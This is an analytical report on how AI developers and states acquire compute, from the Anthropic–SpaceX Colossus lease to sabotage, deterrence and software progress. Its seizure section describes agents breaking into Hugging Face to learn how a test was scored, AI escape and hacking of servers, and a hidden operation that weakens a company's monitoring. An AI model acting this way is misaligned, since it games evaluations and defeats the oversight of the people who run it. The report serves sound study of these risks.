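A competitor that needs more compute within weeks can't wait for new chips, but it may be able to use chips that someone else is already running. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI had equipped in 122 days, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX had bought xAI in February and competes directly with Anthropic by selling the Grok models.

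### The Colossus 1 lease

Anthropic and SpaceX signed the deal in the first days of May, and Anthropic announced it on May 6. According to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic would get more than 300 MW of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. On the day of the announcement, it doubled some usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code.

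Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed the price in its stock market listing documents. Anthropic would pay a lower fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up, then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips, some of them at Colossus 2. Since the full fee applied from July, Anthropic probably had all the chips within two months of signing.

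A new site would have taken much longer, since a conventional data center takes about 22 months to build. Anthropic's other large deals were slower too. Amazon was to supply nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, about eight months after the agreement, and Google's capacity would start to arrive in 2027.

Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of the 1.19 million it estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If the other 105,000 chips are all Nvidia Blackwells, at 2.53 H100e each, they add about 270,000. The whole deal would then have raised Anthropic's compute by almost half, for about $26,500 a year per H100e.

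Leasing from a rival also changes the two companies' relative positions more than new construction does, because the rival loses the capacity that the lessee gains. On the end-of-2025 figures, Anthropic had 1.9 times as much compute as xAI. Building another 300,000 H100e would have raised the ratio to 2.4, while leasing them from xAI raised it to about 4.7. The loss was temporary, since SpaceX kept adding chips at Colossus 2, which had 1.11 million H100e by November, although Anthropic was renting some of those as well.

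### Why each side agreed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at an annualized rate of 80-fold (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)).

SpaceX told investors that the deal was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Grok had too few users to fill the site. One estimate in Fortune (2026) put Grok's revenue at under $1 billion a year and Anthropic's at more than $40 billion.

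SpaceX also had a technical reason to rent capacity to Anthropic, which could use it well when SpaceX could not. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, reported for Bloomberg that SpaceX had hoped to train its best models on three campuses at once. Colossus 1 had aging network equipment, and its links to the other two campuses, more than 10 miles away, were too slow. It also held several generations of chips, while the newer sites used Blackwells more uniformly. Ludlow's sources were anonymous and SpaceX did not comment, but their account is compatible with the company's own.

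Mixed chips slow training because the machines have to stay in step. If half the chips in a cluster are 2.5 times as fast as the rest and every chip gets an equal share of the work, the fast ones finish early and wait. The cluster then does 2 units of work in the time it could have done 3.5, a loss of 43%. Engineers can recover part of this by giving the faster chips more to do. Answering users' questions is much easier on a mixed site, because separate groups of machines can handle separate requests. Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 mainly for this. A developer with several sites can still use a mixed site to help its training, by moving its users there and keeping the uniform clusters for large runs.

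Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thought the lease showed that Grok would not stay among the leading models, because a company trying to keep up would not lease out its capacity (Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). SpaceX had not given up, since it was still training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. But Colossus 1 was available because its owner was behind and the site had awkward faults. A close rival with a good site would have had much less reason to lease it out, so such deals may be uncommon.

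### How the terms changed

Anthropic and SpaceX amended their deal several times. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company filed with US regulators.

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December |
| Total over the term | $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
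| Either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, for two agreements |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Much of the added capacity did not exist in May, so Anthropic was increasingly paying for SpaceX's new construction. So was Google, which agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, SpaceX had to deliver the chips by the end of September, and Google could cancel or take fewer if SpaceX was late.

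SpaceX can take the compute back after the notice period. Musk said the short term was SpaceX's idea, and that the company might need the capacity again if compute became very scarce. A lead that relies on a rival's data center could therefore shrink a lot in three months. But SpaceX now depends on the rent. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. By late November, rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's income, and Musk was sidelining internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine (Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

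It is unclear whether Anthropic or SpaceX will want to end the rental first. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) covered reports in November that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Ten days later, according to Seyfferth's *Musk* (2026), he said Anthropic wanted another 10 GW. He has an obvious interest in making demand look strong.

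### The rental market

A small customer can start using a cloud company's chips almost at once, but very large contracts usually cover data centers that are not finished. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives an idea of the size of these contracts, and most of that money will pay for chips that are not yet installed.

To get running chips, a new customer generally has to wait for another customer's contract to end or persuade the owner to end it early. SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically last three years and let either side leave with 90 days' notice, so a rich buyer could outbid a smaller customer for its chips. Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*), while Anthropic's monthly bill will be about 20 times that. If SpaceX's usual terms apply, it could give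 Reflection's chips to a higher bidder after three months. Contracts without a notice clause protect small customers until they expire.

Buyers who need capacity quickly pay more. Google's deal comes to about $8,400 per chip a month, compared with $3,800 for Anthropic's, though Google's chips are probably newer, which would explain much of the difference. SemiAnalysis thought it realistic that Microsoft would pay SpaceX $50 billion a year per gigawatt to cover a short-term shortage. That is three to five times Dylan Patel's estimate of the market price, but Microsoft had not signed such a contract.

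In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices it called significantly higher than those of its long-term ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that compute cost the company 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. A company can accept this for a few quarters if it expects cheaper capacity later, but it would be an expensive way to acquire a large part of the world's compute.

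Some owners may not want to rent to a leader at any price. Anthropic warned investors that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, might put their own needs first (Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They could also learn about its plans from what it orders. Rivals still have reasons to rent out capacity. Reuters reported that Meta was discussing a lease to Anthropic worth up to $10 billion over two years (cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). At SpaceX's price per H100e, $10 billion would rent about 190,000 H100e for those two years.

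Software also limits which sites a competitor can use. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and a program written for Nvidia's chips needs substantial changes to run well on them, so a developer that uses only Nvidia's chips can't quickly take over a site full of Google's. Anthropic can use chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, but it told investors that the software that assigns work among them took years of investment.

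### Moving chips within a company

Google and Meta can give their AI labs more compute without buying or renting it, by moving chips from other parts of the business. Google had about 4 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million of them. Moving a quarter of the rest would give DeepMind another 600,000, twice what Anthropic got at Colossus 1, and people outside Google might not notice.

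Companies do shift compute from one use to another. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its AI compute about equally between advanced AI and the systems that choose posts and adverts. Later that year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made advanced AI a priority and promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". A company can also free chips by closing products. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the night before Anthropic announced its lease, xAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire several Grok models. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

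A company that moves its own chips to other work gives up whatever they were earning. Adverts pay for much of Google's and Meta's spending on AI, and about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, where customers have contracts. Google's lease from SpaceX is good evidence that this cost is high. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, yet it chose to pay a rival $11 billion a year instead of moving 110,000 of its own chips. It may have wanted Nvidia chips in particular for its cloud customers, in which case the lease is weaker evidence about its spare capacity.

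### Mergers

A competitor that buys a company gets its chips, buildings, power contracts and staff together. When SpaceX bought xAI, about 4% of the world's running compute came under a new parent company, but the same people kept using it for at least three months.

Antitrust review slows large acquisitions. US law requires companies to notify the government of a big merger and normally wait 30 days before completing it. An in-depth investigation often takes about a year, and the government can sue to stop a deal that may substantially reduce competition. Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy the chip designer Arm, and abandoned the deal 17 months later after the Federal Trade Commission sued. A merger between two leading AI developers would probably get at least as much scrutiny. An ordinary rental contract needs no such approval, which partly explains why Anthropic could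 use Colossus 1 within weeks.

Shareholders can reject a sale too, as Core Scientific's did in October 2025 when they voted down a $9 billion offer for the data-center owner from its tenant CoreWeave. A buyer normally takes on the seller's contracts, so a company that buys a cloud provider may collect rent for years before it can use many of the chips itself.

Smaller purchases may become easier if lenders turn cautious. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies whose only income comes from AI data centers, and he expected many of the more than 200 small AI cloud companies to fail or merge. He competes with them, so his forecast may be biased. But a wave of failures would put chips already in operation up for sale when few buyers had money, which would benefit the richest developers most.

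### Government orders

A government can also order a company to serve it ahead of other customers. In the United States, the main law that allows this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose principal provisions lapse unless Congress renews them. The act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to put contracts needed for national defense ahead of other contracts. An order to a cloud company could therefore displace private customers from chips already in operation without changing who owns the chips.

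Requisition is harder in the United States. The Defense Production Act's power to take property expired in 1953. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a military order, but lawmakers wrote it for factories that produce goods, and courts might not extend it to computing services. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 gives its government broader powers to requisition civilian property.

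The U.S. government has used or threatened to use the Defense Production Act on AI developers, but not to take chips. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report very large training runs, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which wanted to restrict how the military used its models. The Pentagon has tried to buy computing capacity instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the department was negotiating with SpaceX for data-center capacity potentially worth billions of dollars.

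A US government requisition could be very large because five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. An order for 10% of their running chips would cover the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, nearly as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The companies would probably sue, and some of the chips are in other countries whose governments might object. Still, no private buyer could obtain that much compute with a single decision.

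### How much could change hands in a year

This rough estimate is for one well-funded private developer that starts with 1.2 million H100e. Of the 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025, the other four leading developers used about 4.9 million. Chinese companies owned about 0.8 million, which an American developer is unlikely to get. That leaves about 9.1 million with everyone else.

| Source | Assumption | H100e gained in a year |
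|---|---|---|
| The other four leading developers | They rent out 5% to 10% of their compute; Colossus 1 alone was 6% | 0.25 to 0.5 million |
| Everyone else, rented chips | Half of the 9.1 million is on three-year contracts, so a third of that comes up for renewal; the developer wins a quarter to three-quarters | 0.4 to 1.1 million |
| Everyone else, chips the owners use | They rent out 5% to 10% | 0.2 to 0.5 million |
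| Total | | About 0.9 to 2.1 million |

This is 5% to 13% of the world's running compute, and it would multiply the developer's stock by 1.7 to 2.8. The weakest assumptions are the share of chips on rental contracts (half) and the share of renewals the developer could win, since there is no good data on either. The estimate also leaves out mergers and government orders, and it assumes the developer can use every type of chip.

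Over a full year, new chips would still add more compute than existing ones. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold, industry adds about 26 million H100e, and a developer that gets a tenth of them exceeds the top of this range. Existing chips are valuable mainly in the first months, before new ones can arrive. If owners rented out spare sites immediately and half the year's renewals fell in the first six months, the developer could gain 0.7 to 1.5 million H100e in those six months.

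That would be a large gain for a developer whose software lead lasted only six months. It also assumes that owners would still see renting to a rival as good business, as they did in 2026. If they believed the leader was about to pull far ahead of everyone else, the other leading developers would probably keep their chips, and the cloud companies might do the same. Smaller users would be the main remaining source, and the leader could obtain their capacity only as fast as their contracts ended.

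## Could an AI system or a state seize or destroy a rival's capacity?

A competitor that can't rent or buy enough capacity could try to seize or destroy a rival's. An AI system acting against its operator has even fewer alternatives, because it can't openly sign a lease.

### Taking compute by intrusion

An AI system that was good enough at hacking could in principle take control of thousands of chips within days without any construction, whereas new chips take months to arrive. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe this possibility in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of AI progress. In January 2027, the safety team at a leading American developer finds that if its new model, Agent-2, escaped, it might be able to hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, avoid detection and use the servers as a base. The team doubts how well this would keep working over the following weeks.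 It also doesn't know whether Agent-2 would want to escape, because it tested only the model's abilities.

Such a base could be small. In the scenario, the developer has about 4 million H100e and uses 6% of them to run 200,000 copies of its next model, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. At a little over one H100e per copy, 10,000 stolen H100e would run about 8,000 copies. A system with that much compute could do a lot of harm, but it would be far from outgrowing the developer it escaped from, which would have 400 times as much compute.

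The officials in the scenario expect thousands of copies of Agent-2 to exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in a 2025 response that the scenario lets the leading AI improve enormously while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. If defenders have comparable AI, they can look for weaknesses in their own systems and fix them first. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone else has comparable AI at the time, a question that also divided Kokotajlo and Davidson.

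*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and broke in, mainly to learn how OpenAI's software scored a test they were taking. This is good evidence that AI agents can already get into a professional company's servers and cooperate for days without human direction. It is much weaker evidence that they could hold a lot of compute, because they weren't trying to acquire any and relied on OpenAI to keep them running. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of their runs had ended, though the agents had also found little there that helped them.

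### Why stolen capacity would be hard to keep

A large theft of compute would cost the victims enough for them to notice. An AI system that took 10% of the compute running at the end of 2025 would have 1.6 million H100e, about as much as Google DeepMind had. That capacity would rent for about $42 billion a year at the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in May, and it would draw 1.3 to 2.3 GW, depending on the type of chip.

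Most AI chips are in use, so if an AI system took them over, paying customers would find their jobs slow or missing, and the owner's bills would no longer match its records of what the machines were doing. Taking over idle chips would not disrupt customers, but the chips would draw power and give off heat with no paying job to account for it. Owners might mistake a takeover of a few hundred chips, spread among many of them, for ordinary faults, but not a takeover of a million.

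The chips also sit in a small number of guarded buildings. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* puts Amazon's New Carlisle site at the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. If those are H100 equivalents, the site had about two-fifths as much compute as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. Staff at such a site can disconnect the network or switch off the electricity. In the central United States, the transmission operator could also cut the power, since the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) requires new large loads to have equipment for remote disconnection.

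An owner would hesitate to switch off a whole site on a suspicion, because at the SpaceX price Colossus 2 earns or saves about $80 million a day. The owner would probably try to isolate the affected servers first, and an intruder might use that time to spread. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people could not rely on pulling the plug on a superintelligent system (one far more capable than humans), because it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Their argument is strongest on whether some copies would survive. Cutting the power to known sites would still remove most of the capacity that a system needed to outgrow a large company.

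Scattered chips would also be much less useful than the same number in one data center. Training a large model requires fast links between machines, which SpaceX reportedly lacked even between its own campuses. Servers stolen from a hundred owners could run many separate copies of a finished model but would be poorly suited to training a better one.

### When the system already runs the data centers

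An AI system that already manages its operator's computers avoids most of these obstacles. It doesn't have to break into buildings, the operator pays for the electricity, and the system may control the software that should detect misuse. The July attack made Cotra (2026), one of its investigators, more worried about this route than about stolen servers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in August, Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. Such an operation could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and take on more of the company's work, until it controlled the company and the development of its next systems.

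This is a personal forecast, and the agents in July had not tried anything like it. But the amounts of compute make it more plausible than a large outside theft. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,400 H100e, enough for more than 10,000 copies at the scenario's ratio, and a busy research company might not notice that some of its experiments served no human's purpose. If the operation then took control of the whole company, it would immediately gain the other 99%. After that, it could grow only as fast as the company could buy or rent more chips, so the usual lead times would apply.

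Cloud providers would remain a check on an AI system that controlled a company renting their data centers. A provider that became suspicious could cut off OpenAI or Anthropic even if their own managers saw nothing wrong. Google owns the data centers that its AI laboratory uses, so no outside provider could cut off a system in control of Google there.

The operator's leaders might also want the system to act for them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a company chief or head of state who keeps the most capable systems for private use, or who has developers build AI with a hidden loyalty to one person. Nobody would need to steal chips, and the company's share of compute would look the same from outside while fewer and fewer people decided how to use it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to tell outsiders how they are using their compute,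 and governments to oversee the leading projects more closely.

### Seizure by a state

Besides hacking a data center, a state might physically seize one, either by taking over a foreign company's site on its own territory or by capturing a site in a war. A captured data center can keep working, because installed chips run without authorization from their maker. The new controller needs electricity, cooling water, spare parts and people who know the site, and it may need to replace software that the owner has erased. Capturing a site the size of Colossus 2 could give a state more compute than all Chinese companies together had running at the end of 2025.

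The gain would happen only once, however. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a captured site's share of the total falls by about 85% in two years. The former owner's government would also probably stop selling chips to the state that took the site.

A fab is much harder to use after a seizure. It needs engineers who know the process and a constant supply of chemicals, spare parts and software from several countries. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on real-time contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan. Both companies had reason to discourage an invasion, but fabs do depend on foreign suppliers. An invader would also need high-bandwidth memory from abroad.

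*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares this kind of dependence with air power. A country that flies aircraft it cannot build relies on the supplier for as long as it flies them. A state that seized a TSMC fab would similarly depend on a supplier, but a hostile one. It would gain few chips but would stop everyone else from getting the fab's chips.

### Gaining by destroying

Destroying a rival's chips also raises the attacker's share of compute. It needs less control than theft because the attacker has to succeed only once, rather than stay undetected for as long as it uses the chips.

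How much an attacker gains depends on how many rivals it has. Suppose there are only two competitors, with 25% and 75% of the world's compute. If the smaller one destroys half of the larger one's chips, its own share rises to 40%. If instead the attacker has 10%, its main rival has 30%, and others have the remaining 60%, destroying half of the rival's chips raises the attacker's share to only about 12%, while the bystanders' share rises to about 71%. The bystanders get most of the benefit, though only the attacker risks retaliation. Sabotage is therefore more tempting in a contest between two superpowers than among a dozen companies.

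The damage also depends on whether the attacker destroys running chips or the supply of new ones. The table shows the victim's compute as a percentage of what it would have had without the attack. In the first row, the victim loses half of its running chips but still receives everything it has ordered. In the second, it keeps its chips but receives no new ones.

| Attack | 2.6-fold growth: after 1 year | After 2 years | 1.5-fold growth: after 1 year | After 2 years |
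|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys half of the running chips | 81% | 93% | 67% | 78% |
| Stops all new chips | 38% | 15% | 67% | 44% |

When compute grows quickly, new deliveries soon replace lost chips, so after the first few months an attack on supply does far more damage than destroying running chips. When growth is slow, the loss of running chips hurts for much longer. Long lead times therefore limit what a competitor can build, but they also make it more rewarding to destroy what rivals have built. The first row also assumes the victim still has buildings and power for the new chips. If the attack destroyed those too, the chips would sit in storage until the victim replaced them. That takes about 22 months for a conventional data center, two and a half years for a typical large transformer and at least four years for a new gas plant.

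The supply of leading-edge chips is unusually exposed because so much of it comes from Taiwan. In *AI 2027*, some Chinese officials respond to a chip shortage by discussing a blockade or invasion of the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a war over Taiwan more likely. But a country that is far behind would catch up slowly even if it stopped its rivals' growth. Suppose China has 5% of the world's compute, its own fabs increase that by half each year, and a war stops all new chips for everyone else. China's share would be about 7% after one year and 29% after five, and China would need more than seven years to match the rest of the world combined. It would probably take longer, because TSMC's Arizona fabs and Samsung would keep producing. Without the war, on the same assumptions, China's share would fall to about 3% in a year.

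In Clancy and Naugle's model, two nations each try to expand their supplies of AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and each can also degrade the other's supplies. Some supplies take longer to expand than others, so a nation with plenty of chips may still stall for lack of power. This suggests that an attacker gains most by damaging whichever input is already scarcest, since damage to a plentiful one changes little. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, and Clancy and Naugle have not yet simulated it, so it gives a good list of what each side could attack but no estimate of how much an attack would achieve.

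### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage caused outages across the region. A month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other US companies as possible targets. It also threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates but did not attack it.

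More than six months after the strikes, Amazon still could not restart several of its sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Tom's Hardware reported in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that Amazon had given no date for recovery and that the Emirates were considering underground data centers.

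This shows that cheap drones can put expensive data centers out of use for a long time. It is weaker evidence about how long rebuilding takes, because a company has little reason to rebuild while the fighting could resume. The March attack may not have caused all of the damage. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles, but the claim is unconfirmed. The sites were ordinary cloud data centers and a tiny part of Amazon's capacity. Amazon has committed $220 billion to infrastructure this year, so the strikes hurt its customers in the Gulf far more than its position in AI.

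### Mutual sabotage

If rivals can destroy each other's data centers but cannot quickly replace their own, the threat of sabotage might discourage any state from trying to pull far ahead. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

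Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have a strong reason to stop a rival from building a superintelligent AI. If the rival controls it, other states are at its mercy, and if the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. Those states could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort strike data centers or threaten other targets. A state that expects this response has little reason to start a race for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already close to deterring each other in this way, without having signed any treaty.

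Protecting data centers from attack would be slow. Hendrycks and colleagues write that no defense can currently stop hypersonic missiles from reaching data centers above ground, and that building one deep underground takes three to five times as long as building a normal one. If a conventional building takes 22 months, an underground one would take five and a half to nine years, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They want states to agree not to build these underground sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also recommend putting large AI sites far from cities, stating in advance which actions would bring which response, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves ordinary users.

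Critics doubt that a threat to attack a rival's AI capacity would be believable. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Cyberattacks might also fail. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States tries to sabotage China's leading AI project but does little damage, because China has moved 40% of its AI compute to one site and cut the site's outside connections. Concentrating chips in this way makes them easier to bomb, so a state whose cyberattacks failed would have to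 decide whether to risk bombing the site.

Deterrence also needs a clear line, and rivals must be able to see when someone crosses it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether security at AI projects would be strong enough to keep terrorists and other groups from getting AI systems, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch progress and interfere with it, as deterrence would require. Satellite images don't reveal what a site's chips are doing. Inspections would help, but a state secretly racing would be the least likely to allow them.

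Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that the threat works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. A government that has not understood the danger may push ahead, and its rivals may then have to choose between a strike and backing down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that deterrence could win time for safety research, and that racing without it would also risk escalation. But they expect any such standoff to be temporary, because chips and software keep improving. Sabotage works best while a dangerous system needs a few enormous data centers. If better software let developers build such a system on far fewer chips, rivals would have much more trouble finding and stopping the project.

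## Can better software widen a lead on the same hardware?

A competitor can also gain on its rivals by running better software on the chips it already has. Software has probably been improving faster than the stock of chips has grown. One recent estimate is that software improves about sixfold a year, compared with 2.6-fold growth in the world's compute.

### What the estimates measure

Better software lets a developer train a model of a given ability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Suppose new methods cut the requirement to a sixth. A developer with 1 million H100e can then train a model that would have taken 6 million H100e with the old methods, so its "effective compute" has grown sixfold on the same hardware.

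The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then fitted this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta used the same methods and data within each family but different amounts of compute, so differences in score reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year in total, so software accounted for a little over half of their progress.

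The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three LLaMA families give yearly gains of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This guess includes the training that follows a model's first pass through a large body of text, which most earlier estimates largely missed. That later training matters a lot, since Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that freely downloadable models whose first stage of training was equally good still improved about half as fast as the best freely downloadable models.

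The cost of using a finished model has fallen faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score drops about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Cheaper and faster chips contribute to these drops, so the 13-fold figure overstates what software would do on fixed hardware.

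Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capability. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, which is less than about five times the total for GPT-4. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a final training run now uses little of a developer's capacity. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s that Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in two and a half days. Most of the remaining time goes to serving customers and running experiments.

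### Where the gains come from

Much of the progress may come from better training data. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, even though they were released almost six years apart and tenfold yearly gains over that time would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and spend billions of dollars on it.

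Some algorithms also help more as training runs grow. In small experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but that is far beyond the range of the experiments. If the pattern holds, a new algorithm gives a larger gain to the competitor with more chips, so software and hardware leads reinforce each other. Two rivals with equal hardware would gain equally once both had the algorithm.

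### When software improvement feeds itself

In a software intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who improve the software again. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains that this feedback loop doesn't always speed up. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work.

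The outcome depends on a number usually written as *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is exactly 1, a doubling of research effort doubles software quality, which doubles the speed of research. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so it takes just as long as the last one. If *r* is above 1, every doubling is quicker than the one before, and if *r* is below 1, every doubling is slower. The general rule is:

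time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table applies the rule to a first doubling that takes four months, roughly the current pace.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 58 months | 18 years |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.4 months | 2.1 years |
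| 2 | 29% shorter | 5 days | 1.1 years |

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that *r*, the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, could be high enough for a runaway loop without any more chips. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for such a loop, and an error in either growth rate makes *r* wrong. Epoch AI thinks some of the estimates used too slow a rate of software progress, threefold a year. Changing it to tenfold would roughly double *r*, but small-scale experiments with transformers imply only 2.2-fold, which would cut *r* by about a quarter.

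Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), modeled what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research. They varied the immediate speed-up from automation, the value of *r*, and how far software can improve before reaching a limit. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The inputs are largely the modelers' judgments, so these percentages are better read as informed guesses.

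### Loops that run through chip factories

AI could also improve chip design or help build more chip factories. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider both of these loops alongside the software loop. They argue that if the software loop never starts or soon stalls, progress could still become very fast through chips, though it might begin more gradually.

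Lead times matter much more when AI improves chips rather than software. Existing fabs can make a better chip design, but manufacturers need five to seven months to turn wafers into finished accelerators, and engineers normally test sample chips before ordering large numbers. Design, testing and production therefore take most of a year, even if AI finishes the design in an afternoon. If the improvement requires new fabs, it takes three to five years and becomes part of the wider industrial explosion. A fab begun at the start of a year-long software explosion would produce nothing before the explosion ended.

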